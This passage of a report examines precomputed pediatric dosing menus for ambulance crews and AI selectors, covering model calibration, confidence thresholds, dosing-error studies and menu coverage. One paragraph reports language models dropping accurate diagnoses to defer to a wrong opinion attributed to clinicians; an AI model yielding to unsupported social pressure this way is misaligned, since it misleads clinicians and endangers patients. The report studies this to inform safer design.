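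Similar entries make each of those chances larger. Jev scored 59.8% on the difficult cases, which had four options, with the wrong ones taken from other AI models' mistakes. It scored 74.8% on exam questions with six options. Four plausible options can therefore be harder than six ordinary ones, though the cases themselves were also harder. Dosing menus are full of near-duplicates, such as the same drug given into the muscle or into the nose, or doses for patients weighing 12 to 14 kg and 15 to 18 kg. Curai's labeller could merge similar entries because they were interchangeable, but different doses can't be merged this way.

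Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. The model either chose within small groups and then among the winners, or chose several times from shuffled lists, and the researchers combined the results. Each remedy added roughly 20 points for a small model choosing from 160 options. A dosing table is already organised in stages, by drug, route and weight band. If the model supplies those three values, ordinary software can look up the entry in a table of any length.

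### Reading the case

The model must then get the values right. A patient's notes may contain a weight from last year's check-up, a parent's guess and today's reading, some in pounds and some in kilograms. MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems with patient notes, tests this reading step together with the arithmetic. Software can catch some mistakes by comparing values, for instance by rejecting a weight of 33 kg for a two-year-old, but it would accept last year's weight. Notes contain plenty of numerical data and irrelevant findings, both of which Jev's developer lists among the model's weaknesses, according to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho.

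Notes also contain other people's opinions. In Fang and colleagues' study, after the models had made a diagnosis, the researchers told them that someone else favoured a particular wrong one, without adding any medical findings. Every model ended up 4.6 to 38.2 points less accurate when the opinion was attributed to "experienced clinicians" than to neighbours without medical training. These models composed their diagnoses, but a selector that reads a colleague's mistaken guess in the notes could plausibly go wrong in the same way.

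If a value is missing, the system can ask for it. In *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026), GPT-4o interviewed simulated psychiatric patients by choosing up to 20 questions from a fixed bank, which is itself a menu. It recovered 10.6 percentage points more of the required information than a fixed order of questions. When the patients were guarded and terse, it still recovered 89%, while the fixed order did much worse. The study used only four simulated patients, and real ones may be less cooperative.

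### Confidence thresholds

A selector that gives a probability p for its chosen entry makes it possible to set a threshold t. The system accepts the choice if p is at least t and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the trade-off with two quantities, which for a menu are:

share accepted = P(p ≥ t)

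error rate among accepted choices = P(wrong | p ≥ t)

Raising t usually lowers both. Where to set it depends on what mistakes cost, an idea that *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Chow in 1970. Suppose a wrong entry costs W and passing the case to a person costs H. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, so the system should accept when

(1 − p)W < H, or p > 1 − H/W

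If a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as a call to the hospital, the threshold is 0.98.

This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 98% of the choices with a probability of 0.98 are right. Freyer and colleagues found large differences in calibration between models. Among Jev's answers with a probability of at least 0.90, the average probability was 0.982 and 98.3% were right. Solar Decide, another decision model, had almost the same average, 0.979, but only 89.2% of its answers in this range were right. Across all 13 models, the error rate for answers in this range ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%.

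Jev's results on this test resemble Curai's. Jev got 149 of the 1,273 questions wrong, but only 15 of those errors were among the 877 answers above the threshold. A person would have had to review the other 396 answers, about a third of which were wrong. That would be a good use of a reviewer's time if one were available. However, a threshold that works on routine cases can fail on hard ones. On the difficult published cases, the same threshold accepted only 17% of Jev's answers, and almost a quarter of those were wrong.

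Poor calibration is often fixable. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a decision model to estimate hospital patients' risk of dying. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died about 93% of the time. But its probabilities were off by 0.286 on average. A two-parameter correction, fitted to between 50 and 200 local cases, reduced this error to 0.007 without changing the patients' ranking.

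A poor ranking is harder to repair. In one set-up in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026), the language model Gemma4-12B had an average confidence of 0.977 when it was right and 0.934 when it was wrong, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, ranked its answers well despite being overconfident. On exam questions it was much more overconfident than Jev, but when each model kept only the half of its answers it was most confident in, both were right about 94% of the time. Even a good ranking only compares the entries on the list, so the top entry can have a high probability and still not fit the patient.

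Some selectors also give inconsistent results when run again on the same question. Jev chose the same option in all three runs on 98% of questions, but the probability it gave that option was identical on only 45%. If cases below 0.90 go to a reviewer, a case at 0.91 today could be at 0.89 tomorrow and need review.

To set a threshold, an operator needs cases with known answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping that total within the target error rate. The margin is large when cases are few. With no errors in n accepted cases, the true error rate could still be about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 error-free cases. Collecting that many is feasible for a whole menu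 but rarely for each entry. *MoBayes* (2026), a system for clinical conversations, used one threshold for every disease because its 50 tuning cases included too few examples of each. With a single threshold, a good average can hide a rare entry that the selector usually gets wrong.

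## What precomputed doses do to error rates

### Doses worked out without a card

Paramedics who worked out children's doses themselves often got them wrong. Hoyle, Davis and colleagues (2012), in *Medication Dosing Errors in Pediatric Patients Treated by Emergency Medical Services*, checked the records of eight Michigan ambulance agencies from January 2004 to March 2006. They counted a dose as wrong if it differed by at least 20% from the correct dose for the weight or tape colour the crew recorded. By that standard, 125 of 360 doses (34.7%) given to children aged 11 or under were wrong.

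| Drug | Main use | Wrong doses |
|--|--|--|
| Albuterol | Asthma | 55 of 236 (23%) |
| Atropine | Slow heartbeat | 20 of 41 (49%) |
| Diphenhydramine | Allergic reactions | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Epinephrine (adrenaline) | Cardiac arrest, severe allergic reactions | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Dextrose, naloxone | Low blood sugar, opioid overdose | 3 of 6 (50%) |

Albuterol makes the overall error rate misleadingly low. It accounted for two-thirds of the doses and requires no calculation, because every child gets the same 2.5 mg. Among the other drugs, 70 of 124 doses (56%) were wrong. Albuterol is effectively a menu with one entry, yet crews still got the dose wrong almost a quarter of the time, nearly always by giving about half. Hoyle and colleagues suspect that paramedics mistook the premeasured vial for an adult dose and gave only part of it.

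Lack of practice probably contributed to the errors. Over the 27 months, only 132 of the 425 paramedics gave any of these drugs to a child. Every ambulance carried a length-based tape with printed doses for some of the drugs, but crews did not have to use it. When they recorded using it, 37% of atropine doses were wrong, compared with 71% otherwise. For epinephrine, 67% were wrong with the tape and 50% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

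Newer and much larger records are no more reassuring. Sriram Ramgopal and Christian Martin-Gill studied children under 18 treated by about 2,000 American ambulance agencies in 2020 and 2021. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Prehospital medication dosing deviates from recommended weight-based guidelines* (2023), only 42.6% of doses of ten common drugs were within 20% of the national guidelines for the child's recorded weight. The rate was highest for methylprednisolone, a steroid, at 75.1%. It was lowest for diazepam and lorazepam, which are in the same drug family as midazolam, at 19.5% and 21.2%. Three-quarters of lorazepam doses were too low.

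Not all of these deviations are mistakes. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2023), which published the study, lists both dosing errors and differences between protocols as possible causes. A crew whose protocol sets midazolam at 0.1 mg/kg would be 50% below a guideline of 0.2 mg/kg even if it followed a card perfectly. The pattern was reversed for epinephrine given into a vein during cardiac arrest, with 48.4% of doses too high and 4.4% too low. Some of those patients may have been teenagers who got the adult dose of 1 mg, which is twice the right amount for someone who weighs 50 kg. In Healio's *Children commonly receive wrong doses of medicine during EMS encounters* (2023), Ramgopal argued for more standard protocols and said that even a range of permitted doses can make the job too hard.

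### Cards that list the volume

In 2014, Michigan adopted a dosing reference that all its ambulance agencies must use. It is a fixed table that lists each dose in milligrams and millilitres, with colours that match the length-based tape. *Dosing Errors Made by Paramedics During Pediatric Patient Simulations* (Hoyle, Ekblad and colleagues, 2019) then tested crews from 15 agencies in 142 simulations with manikins. The cases were a seizing infant, an infant in cardiac arrest, an 18-month-old with a burn and a five-year-old in allergic shock. Crews used their own equipment and had to measure, draw up and inject each dose while two observers scored them. The study compared the results with simulations run before Michigan adopted the reference.

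| Drug and case | Correct before | Correct after |
|--|--|--|
| Midazolam for a seizure | 24% | 66% |
| Dextrose for low blood sugar | 6% | 71% |
| Epinephrine into muscle for allergic shock | 25% | 73% |
| Epinephrine into a vein for cardiac arrest | 31% | 73% |

The midazolam row probably overstates the card's effect. The earlier protocol had crews give the drug into a vein or bone, whereas the later figure is for a first dose into muscle, which is simpler. The state also introduced online training with the card, which may explain some of the improvement. But the gains are large for all four, and the researchers knew of no other significant change in the period.

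Across all drugs, 31.2% of the doses in the new simulations were still wrong, compared with 34.7% in the old ambulance records. The two figures aren't directly comparable. Albuterol made up most of the old sample but was absent from the new one. The old study also used the weight the crew had recorded, whereas a dose in the simulations counted as wrong if the crew had misjudged the manikin's weight.

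The best evidence from real patients comes from Denver, where the ambulance service introduced the Handtevy field guide in 2015. The guide is a fixed table that lists doses in millilitres by age. *Medication Errors in Pediatric Patients after Implementation of a Field Guide* (Rappaport, Markowitz and colleagues, 2022) compared 274 doses from 2014 with 483 doses from August 2017 to July 2019, all for children under 13. The share within 20% of the right dose rose from 51.1% to 89.4%. Overdoses fell from 31% of doses to 4.4%, and underdoses from 17.8% to 6.2%. Before the guide, 13 of 22 epinephrine doses given into a vein or bone were too high, by an average of 146%, and afterwards all 20 were correct.

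The mix of drugs changed between the two periods, but this explains very little of the improvement. The later period included, for example, 32 doses of an anti-nausea tablet, all correct. But if crews had given the drugs in the same proportions as in 2014 and been as accurate with each as they were later, 88.8% of doses would have been correct.

A bigger problem is that the researchers judged the two periods differently. They compared the 2014 doses with the child's recorded weight, but the later doses with the guide's own dose for the child's age. The standard dose for age five therefore counts as correct even for a heavy five-year-old. Handtevy put fewer than half of the Orange County children in the right weight category, so the Denver figure would be lower if the researchers had used real weights. The 2014 figure has a similar weakness, since paramedics had estimated some of the recorded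 weights by eye. The study is convincing evidence that crews copied doses from the guide more reliably than they had calculated them, but much weaker evidence about whether the doses suited the children.

*What the card has to list*

Listing doses only in milligrams may not prevent errors in volume. Wallace, Tidwell and Powell (2016), in *Paramedic Pediatric Medication Errors and High Reliability Solutions*, tested 114 Tennessee paramedics with an average of 14 years' experience. With a length-based tape, pen, paper and a calculator, the paramedics got the milligrams right for a 9 kg child 81% of the time but the millilitres only 35% of the time. In at least 46% of cases, they had the right dose but converted it into the wrong volume. With precalculated charts and a 22 kg child, they got both right 96% of the time and drew the correct volume into a syringe 93% of the time, up from 37%.

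Everyone did the test without charts first, and a larger child's doses may be easier to measure, so the charts may not account for the whole gain. But an earlier programme in California also suggests that precomputed doses help. Its reference listed milligrams only, and Hoyle and colleagues note that the programme raised the share of correct epinephrine doses from 44.2% to 64.9%, a smaller improvement than Michigan's. In a national survey that Shah and colleagues cite, most paramedics thought that a card with doses in millilitres for a specific weight could prevent errors.

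### When the menu's own dose is in dispute

Campagne, Young and colleagues (2015), in *Pediatric Tape*, tested another fixed table, a length-based tape made for the US National Park Service. Twenty newly trained medics each treated two simulated children, one with the tape and one with their usual methods. The researchers counted a dose as wrong if it was more than 25% off. They found no errors in 40 doses with the tape and five in 38 without it.

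Two of the five errors look like confusion between pounds and kilograms. One medic gave a 9 lb infant 135 mg of acetaminophen, the right dose for 9 kg. Another gave a 22 lb toddler 22 mg of diphenhydramine, the right dose for 22 kg. A tape that gives the dose directly from the child's length makes it much harder to confuse the units.

The score of zero depends on a decision about epinephrine, though. The toddler weighed 10 kg and should have had 0.1 mg by weight, but the tape listed 0.3 mg, so the researchers accepted any dose from 0.1 to 0.3 mg. Seven of the ten medics with the tape gave 0.3 mg. If the researchers had applied their 25% limit to the dose by weight, they would have counted seven errors with the tape and eight without. The Park Service deliberately uses the same epinephrine dose for a wide range of weights because it considers a high dose of a life-saving drug better than a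 delay. Those seven medics followed the menu correctly, so any objection to giving a toddler 0.3 mg is an objection to the menu.

The 25% limit matters too. Nine of the ten midazolam doses with the tape were 0.5 mg, which is 25% above the 0.4 mg that this 4 kg infant would get at 0.1 mg/kg. If 0.1 mg/kg is the right dose, those nine would be errors at Michigan's 20% limit, and the tape would do worse than no tape.

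The tape did save time. Medics took an average of 8 seconds to choose a midazolam dose with it and 27 seconds without it, and the savings for acetaminophen and diphenhydramine were similar. It made no difference to the time for epinephrine, whose dose they had been expected to memorise. Timing ended when they named a dose, so it did not include drawing up the drug.

### Apps that calculate the dose

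The strongest trial, *Effect of a Mobile App on Prehospital Medication Errors* (Siebert, Bloudeau and colleagues, 2021), tested a verified formula in an app called PedAMINES. It randomly assigned 150 paramedics from 14 Swiss ambulance centres to use the app or their conventional methods. Each paramedic prepared and injected four drugs for a manikin representing an 18-month-old in cardiac arrest, for a total of 600 doses. A preparation counted as an error if the dose was more than 10% off, if the paramedic needed help with the calculation, or if sodium bicarbonate, which must be diluted, was prepared at the wrong strength.

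| Drug | Errors with usual methods | Errors with the app |
|--|--|--|
| Epinephrine | 57.9% | 5.4% |
| Midazolam | 73.7% | 6.8% |
| Dextrose | 19.7% | 4.1% |
| Sodium bicarbonate | 100% | 6.8% |
| All four | 62.8% | 5.7% |

The estimated reduction was 66.5 percentage points, although simple subtraction gives 57.1. The larger number comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between drugs, centres and paramedics, with a 95% interval of 32.6 to 83.8 points. The app also cut the average time from prescription to injection by 47 seconds, or about 20%, which is the clearest evidence that an aid can speed up the whole process of giving a drug.

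Two features of the trial made the app easier to use correctly. An investigator told every paramedic that the child weighed 12 kg and repeated it before each drug, so nobody could enter a misjudged weight. The paramedics also had five minutes of training with the app just before the test, whereas on a real call their training might have been months earlier. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* (2017) explains that Siebert's team built the app, PedAMINES, themselves. An independent test would be more convincing, but the team's involvement is unlikely to account for a gap this large. Two reviewers agreed completely on the errors in the videos they both scored, and the app kept a significant advantage even when the researchers ignored deviations of up to 50%.

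In *The Use of PediSTAT Application by Paramedics Working in Saudi Arabia*, Alharthy, Abuhaimed and colleagues (2025) tested another calculating app on 63 paramedics in Riyadh. The paramedics read four written cases and had an hour to fill in the drug, dose and route, with a 10% margin of error for doses. With the app, correct midazolam doses rose from 68.8% to 93.5%, and correct doses for low blood sugar from 37.5% to 80.6%. Correct epinephrine doses rose from 71.9% to 90.3%, but that increase could be due to chance. The researchers did not time the answers, and the paramedics did not draw up any drugs, so the study tests working out a dose but not preparing it.

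The Riyadh results also show that paramedics using a dose calculator can still choose the wrong drug or route. In the asthma case, the share of correct doses rose from 18.8% to 67.7% with the app, and the same share of app users, 67.7%, chose a correct drug. Probably the paramedics who picked the right drug got its dose right, and the others got an accurate dose of a wrong drug. More than a quarter of the app's users also chose a wrong route for epinephrine.

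### A table against a formula

Most of these studies compare an aid with memory, mental arithmetic or whatever the paramedics normally use. Fewer compare the two kinds of menu with each other, which is the comparison needed to choose between them. *A Mobile Device App to Reduce Time to Drug Delivery* made that comparison by having emergency nurses prepare one infusion with PedAMINES and another with a printed table of infusion rates. According to *Handheld Computer Devices to Support Clinical Decision-making in Acute Nursing Practice*, a systematic scoping review, the trial had 20 nurses, and the app significantly reduced preparation time, delivery time and errors. A later trial with 128 nurses also favoured the app.

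*Identifying the data elements and functionalities of clinical decision support systems*, a systematic review of 12 studies, includes one more comparison of speed, an Israeli study in which paramedics worked out doses faster with a graphic calculator than with a handbook. A newer Spanish trial, *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, does not help much with this question because its comparison group could use printed tables, calculators or nothing.

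PedAMINES may work better than a table of rates because it guides the user through each step of mixing and measuring the infusion, not because of its formula. A table with the same instructions might do as well. Still, there is no sign that people do better with a fixed list than with a checked calculation. Both designs seem to help because somebody has settled the calculation and the units before the emergency.

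### Drugs already in the syringe

A service can also put the menu on the syringe. Colour-coded prefilled syringes contain a drug that is ready to inject, and coloured bands on the barrel match the zones of the length-based tape. The paramedic pushes out the excess and gives the rest, without reading a card or converting a volume. *Color-coded prefilled medication syringes decrease time to delivery and dosing errors* (Stevens, Hernandez and Jones, 2015) reports a randomised crossover trial in simulations, in which paramedics gave doses faster and more accurately with these syringes than with ordinary drug kits. But Siebert and colleagues noted in 2021 that no manufacturer was yet selling them in standard volumes for children.

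Hospitals can do something similar in their own pharmacies. *Prediluted-prefilled color-labeled medication syringes decrease time to administration and dosing error* (Ambreen, Hussain and colleagues, 2024) reports a study at the Aga Khan University Hospital in which pharmacists diluted dopamine, a drug that supports blood pressure, and supplied it in labelled syringes. Nurses caring for 40 patients gave it faster and with fewer dosing errors than when they prepared it on the ward. The study covered only one drug, but it involved real patients, and it shifted the dilution from nurses to pharmacists, who do it every day.

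### Errors that survive a correct entry

Michigan's simulations show that dosing errors can still happen when a card lists the right volume. The first problem is choosing the wrong column. A wrong weight led to a dosing error in 18 of the 142 simulations. Crews asked the child's parent for a weight in 55 simulations but based their doses on the answer in only 17, even though systematic reviews have found parents' estimates more accurate than the tape. However, parents tend to answer in pounds, so relying on them would have reintroduced the confusion that the Park Service's tape avoids.

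Dilution caused more striking errors. Michigan's ambulances carry midazolam at 5 mg/mL, but the card tells crews to dilute it to 1 mg/mL before injecting it into a vein. The paramedic takes a 10 mL syringe of saline, pushes out 6 mL, draws in 1 mL of the drug, attaches a three-way valve and moves the dose into a smaller syringe. Of the 18 doses given this way, 7 were correct (39%), compared with 21 of 32 undiluted doses injected into muscle (66%).

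Some paramedics read the card's volume correctly but thought it meant the undiluted drug, and planned to flush it through with saline. If the card listed 1 mL of diluted midazolam, which contains 1 mg, they would give 1 mL of the undiluted drug, which contains 5 mg. The largest intravenous midazolam overdoses were five times the correct dose. One crew made the opposite mistake with epinephrine. They diluted it because they diluted all drugs for children, although the card has no instruction to dilute it, and gave a tenth of the correct dose. Another crew could not follow the card's instructions for diluting dextrose and gave a different drug.

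Air was also a problem. The valve holds 0.2 to 0.3 mL of it, which goes into the small syringe unless someone first fills the valve with drug, and no one did this. In a 1 mL dose, that much air alone can cause a 20% to 30% underdose. Observers found air in 31 of 264 syringes, one of which contained only air.

Six of the 70 epinephrine doses in cardiac arrest were ten times too large. A crew can make this error by emptying the standard syringe, which holds 1 mg in 10 mL, into a 10 kg infant who needs only 1 mL. Michigan tells crews to transfer the dose to a smaller syringe, but a crew in a hurry can skip that step. *Analysis of an Intervention for Emergency Medical Services Personnel* reports that researchers in Oregon made a similar recommendation after simulations with infants, which was to draw doses of 1 mL or less into a 1 mL syringe.

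Crews can also fail to give a drug that is on the card. In the simulations of allergic shock, 6 of 36 crews never gave epinephrine, the only drug on the card that could reverse it. Hoyle and colleagues suspect the card contributed, because it reserved epinephrine for severe symptoms and listed the drugs alphabetically, which put albuterol and diphenhydramine first. The layout may have helped with seizures. Low blood sugar appeared directly below seizures on the card, and the share of crews who forgot to check a seizing child's blood sugar fell from 64% before the card to 19% with it. No one has tested either explanation separately, but a menu's order and wording are worth checking along with its numbers.

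Finally, people sometimes override the listed dose. Denver's crews gave exactly the listed dose only 68.5% of the time, and 4 of their 17 nasal midazolam doses were too low. Rappaport and colleagues think some paramedics may have started low, intending to give more if needed. The half-doses of albuterol in Michigan suggest the same caution.

The Swiss app had far fewer of these problems, although one error with it was also ten times the right dose. Only 5 of 74 paramedics got sodium bicarbonate wrong with it, the same number as for midazolam, which did not need diluting. Since the app covers preparation steps as well as the dose, a menu entry probably works better as a short procedure than as a single number. An AI system that only displays an entry leaves all the later steps to a person. One that controls a pump would make some of those steps unnecessary, but would also remove the person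 who might notice an absurd dose.

### How comparable the results are

The error rates for the Swiss app (5.7%), the Denver guide (10.6%) and Michigan's card (31.2%) don't show which is best, because the studies set different limits and defined the right dose differently.

| Study | Type of menu | Error limit | Right dose based on | Effect on time |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Hoyle and colleagues, Michigan | Fixed table | 20% | Manikin's weight | Not reported |
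| Rappaport and colleagues, Denver | Fixed table | 20% | Recorded weight, later the guide's dose for age | Not reported |
| Wallace and colleagues, Tennessee | Fixed table | 20% | Stated weight | Not reported |
| Campagne and colleagues, Park Service | Fixed table | 25% | Manikin's weight, except for epinephrine | Dose chosen faster for three of four drugs |
| Siebert and colleagues, Switzerland | Verified formula | 10% | Stated weight | Drug given 47 seconds sooner |
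| Alharthy and colleagues, Riyadh | Verified formula | 10% | Written case | Not measured |

A strict error limit puts tables at a disadvantage to formulas, because a table gives one dose for a whole band of weights. San Diego's midazolam entry is 17% too low for an 18 kg child, so it would count as an error at a 10% limit, but not at a 20% limit, even if the paramedic followed it perfectly.

How researchers look for errors matters at least as much. In Michigan, observers saw air bubbles and botched dilutions that the crews often failed to notice. Denver's researchers had only the crews' written reports, in which a paramedic who believed the dose was correct would have recorded it as correct. Some of the difference between 31.2% and 10.6% is therefore probably due to which errors the researchers could detect. Denver's guide also had no dilution steps like Michigan's, which may be a real advantage.

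The evidence that precomputed doses reduce errors is strong. Randomised trials, before-and-after studies and patient records all show fewer errors, and the reductions are usually too large for small biases to explain. The size of the reduction in real ambulances is much less certain, because the only large randomised trial used manikins and the main study of patients changed its standard halfway through.

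None of these studies shows that children do better with precomputed doses. Hoyle and colleagues (2012) could not match the ambulance records to hospital records, so they could not tell which errors had caused harm, and they thought some were unlikely to matter. In a count of errors, a dose 21% too high also counts the same as one ten times too high. The time savings might matter more. Siebert and colleagues cite research suggesting that each minute saved in preparing emergency drugs may raise the odds of surviving a cardiac arrest by 9%. On that estimate, saving 47 seconds would raise them by about 7%, if the saving carried over to real emergencies and if speed itself, rather than something associated with it, improves survival. PediDOSE, which measures whether the child's seizure has stopped, should give the first good evidence on outcomes.

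## What menus leave out

A child can be off-menu in three ways. The child may fall outside the bands, the menu may lack the drug or use the child needs, or the listed dose may be wrong because of a factor the bands don't include, such as kidney failure.

### Patients outside the bands

The Broselow tape covers children 46 to 146.5 cm long, who weigh roughly 3 to 34 kg, according to EMS1, a trade publication for ambulance crews. It has no zone for very small newborns, but far more children are too long for it. *How and Why Paediatric Weight Estimation Systems Fail* (Wells and Goldstein, 2020) found that 14.5% of 332 children aged up to 16 in Johannesburg were too long for the tape. *Weight estimation in Paediatrics* reports that 509 of 1,965 Nigerian children aged 1 to 12 (26%) were too long.

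The share in ambulances is probably lower. Shah and colleagues class the 12- and 13-year-olds in PediDOSE, who make up 8% of its expected patients, as taller than the tape. In Orange County, 24 of the 312 children in the Broselow group (also 8%) had a recorded weight or length outside the tape's zones. But one of the 24 was a baby who belonged on the tape. Knudsen-Robbins and colleagues note that the crew had recorded the baby's weight as 1.4 kg instead of 4.33 kg.

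Studies of the tape's accuracy often leave these children out. *Validity of Broselow tape for estimating the weight of children* excluded 56 of 498 children for being too tall or too heavy. Counting those 56 as misses would cut the share of estimates within 10% of the true weight from 65.8% to 58%.

A child who is too long for the tape is at least easy to notice. *Too big for the tape* points out that a heavy child of ordinary height is not, because the tape still gives a weight and a colour. Wells and Goldstein measured how far off that weight is:

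| Build | Children | Average error | Within 10% of actual weight | Within 10% of ideal weight |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Thin | 46 | 15% too high | 26% | 87% |
| Normal | 218 | 4% too low | 69% | 82% |
| Fat | 58 | 26% too low | 7% | 72% |
| Severely obese | 15 | 36% too low | 0% | 73% |

The last column matters because actual weight isn't always the right basis for a dose. *Medication Dosing Safety for Pediatric Patients* explains that most ambulance drugs dissolve in water rather than fat, and that doses of these drugs are better based on ideal weight, meaning a typical weight for the child's height. For those drugs, the tape's low figure for an obese child may be about right. Midazolam is an exception because it dissolves in fat, so a heavy child gets too little, although crews can often give more if the first dose doesn't work. Thin children, however, need doses based on their actual weight,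 which the tape overestimates.

Adding a score for the child's build closed much of the gap. One tape that includes this score came within 10% of actual weight for 64% of the fat children and 67% of the thin ones. Wells helped to develop that tape, and the researchers took the measurements themselves on children who did not need emergency treatment, so crews would probably do worse.

### Drugs and uses not listed

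*A Comparison of Medications in 38 Pediatric EMS Protocols* (Epstein, Antevy and Hardigan, 2016) compared the Broselow tape with the protocols of 38 American ambulance services. On average, the tape lacked 38% of the drugs in a protocol. For 10% of the drugs that appeared in both, the tape's dose was at least 30% higher than the protocol's. Antevy founded the company that makes the rival Handtevy system, but anyone with the tape and the protocols could repeat the comparison.

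Ondansetron (for nausea), diphenhydramine, morphine and albuterol were among the drugs most often missing from the tape. Albuterol's absence hardly matters if every child gets the same dose. The published abstract also lists epinephrine for allergic shock as missing, but the researchers' poster lists it among the drugs with the wrong dose. Either way, a crew could not rely on the tape for it.

A menu can also list a drug for a different purpose than the one needed. In *5-Year Experience with Prehospital Antiarrhythmic Medication in Pediatrics*, Kraft, Patel and Fales (2016) searched Michigan's ambulance records for children under 13 who received a drug for a dangerously fast heartbeat. They found one child who got lidocaine for that reason and seven who got it to numb a bone before an infusion. A menu entry for lidocaine as a heart drug would not have applied to those seven.

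Data from hospital infusion pumps come closer than a count of missing drugs to measuring how often people need those drugs. A smart pump has a library of drugs with standard strengths and dose limits, which nurses can bypass by programming the pump by hand. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, found that nurses used the library for 96.1% of 13.7 million infusions between 2014 and 2020. The rate ranged from 73% to 99% across the hospitals' data sets. In newborn care, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* reports an average of 87%.

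These are rough measures of coverage. A nurse in a hurry may bypass the library even though it has the right drug, or may pick a similar drug because the right one is missing. Souza and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer Baxter, had no information on why nurses did either.

### Conditions the bands ignore

The kidneys clear many drugs from the blood, so if they fail, repeated doses that are right for a child's weight can build up to a harmful level. Chronic kidney disease affects about 2.7 in 1,000 children, according to *Anti-infective Medicines Use in Children and Neonates With Pre-existing Kidney Dysfunction*. In children's intensive care, however, *Frequency of Exposure of Nephrotoxic Drugs and Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* (Ahmed, Shahzad and colleagues, 2020) reports a 27% rate of acute kidney injury. A menu that leaves out kidney function may therefore work well in a general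 clinic but badly in intensive care.

Drug interactions follow the same pattern. *Prevalence of potential drug-drug interactions in Swedish pediatric outpatients* found potential interactions in 1.4% of children taking at least two drugs and cites an American study that found them in 49% of hospital stays. The two studies classified interactions differently, and only 5% of the hospital stays involved a combination that doctors should avoid altogether.

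For seizures, the most common detail a menu leaves out may be a dose that somebody has already given. A card based only on weight lists the same midazolam dose even if a parent has just given the child diazepam. *Treatment of community-onset, childhood convulsive status epilepticus* (Chin, Neville and colleagues, 2008) followed 240 episodes in north London in which a child had a seizure of at least 30 minutes or repeated seizures without waking. Parents or other carers had given treatment before the child reached hospital in 54 of them (23%).

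Children who got more than two doses of benzodiazepines, the drug family that includes midazolam and diazepam, had 2.9 times the odds of dangerously weak breathing. Some of that difference may be due to the stubborn seizures that made a third dose necessary. Skipping the ambulance's dose could also be wrong, because 38 of 48 diazepam doses from carers were below the recommended amount. *Clinical Audit of the Emergency Management of Convulsive Status Epilepticus in Children*, a small audit from 2026, also found that just over a quarter of the children who needed intensive care had received more than two doses, and that a quarter of all doses were too low. A suitable menu entry would have to depend on what the child had already received, how much and when.

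### Why the gaps persist

Every factor that builders add multiplies the number of entries:

40 drugs × 10 weight bands × 2 routes = 800 entries

800 × 3 levels of kidney function = 2,400

2,400 × 2 (earlier dose or none) = 4,800

Forty drugs is a realistic number, since the National Park Service medics whom Campagne and colleagues tested are allowed to give 32. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check an entry, 800 entries take about 27 hours and 4,800 take 160 hours, or four working weeks. Checking interactions would add more time, because 40 drugs form 780 pairs.

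Some drugs have the same dose in all ten bands, and many have only one sensible route, so not every combination needs its own entry. But a person still has to decide how much to reduce each drug's dose for each level of kidney function.

A longer menu also means each entry is used less often, so there is less evidence about whether it is right. Michigan's ambulance crews gave drugs to 13,434 children under 13 in five years. Spread evenly over 2,400 entries, that is about one child per entry per year, far too few to reveal a dose that is somewhat wrong. Leaving out a rare combination can therefore be sensible, as long as the builders know roughly how many patients it affects.

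### Estimating coverage before launch

Builders can estimate coverage from past records. They sort the cases into kinds, such as one drug for one use in one weight band, and count how many kinds appear. Some kinds will be missing from the records altogether, and the Good-Turing estimate gives the chance that the next case belongs to one of them. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. If N is the number of cases and N₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once:

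chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ ÷ N

If 100 kinds appear only once in 5,000 recorded cases, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is about 100 ÷ 5,000, or 2%. This works because a recorded case would have been new to the rest of the records only if it was the sole example of its kind. That is true of 100 of the 5,000 cases, so about 2% of future cases should be new as well. The margin of error due to chance is around half a percentage point either way.

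That 2% assumes that the menu has a suitable entry for every kind in the records. Suppose the builders leave off the 100 kinds they saw only once. By the same reasoning, those kinds make up 2N₂ ÷ N of future cases, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 40, that adds 80 ÷ 5,000, or 1.6%, so the menu would miss about 3.6% of cases.

The estimate depends on how the builders define a kind of case. If "a seizing child" is one kind, hardly anything will look new. If a kind includes the child's exact weight, kidney function and every earlier dose, almost every case will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. The definition should separate two cases only when they need different entries, and the records must contain whatever distinguishes them. If crews never write down kidney disease, the estimate won't show that the menu leaves it out.

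The method also assumes that cases are independent. In the London study, one child whose epilepsy did not respond to the usual drugs had eight episodes. Counting by episode makes a rare kind of patient look common and N₁ one too low. Counting each child once per kind avoids this.

Most importantly, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones. Rectal diazepam accounted for 96% of the seizure treatments given before hospital in London from 2002 to 2004. A menu built from those records would lack midazolam given through the nose or into muscle, which is now the recommended first treatment in American ambulances, and the estimate would not have predicted that change.

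A change in the patient population can do as much harm. In *A validation of the PAWPER XL-MAC tape for total body weight estimation*, Wells (2019) calculated the weights that two editions of the Broselow tape would estimate for 1.7 million children under five in 51 low- and middle-income countries. The manufacturer had adjusted the 2011 edition because the 2007 edition underestimated weight in populations with many obese children.

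| Children | Share of sample | Within 10%, 2007 edition | Within 10%, 2011 edition |
|--|--|--|--|
| Underweight | 23.1% | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| Normal weight | 59.7% | 88.7% | 84.1% |
| Obese | 1.5% | 3.5% | 7.9% |
| All, including those between groups | 100% | 64.3% | 55.5% |

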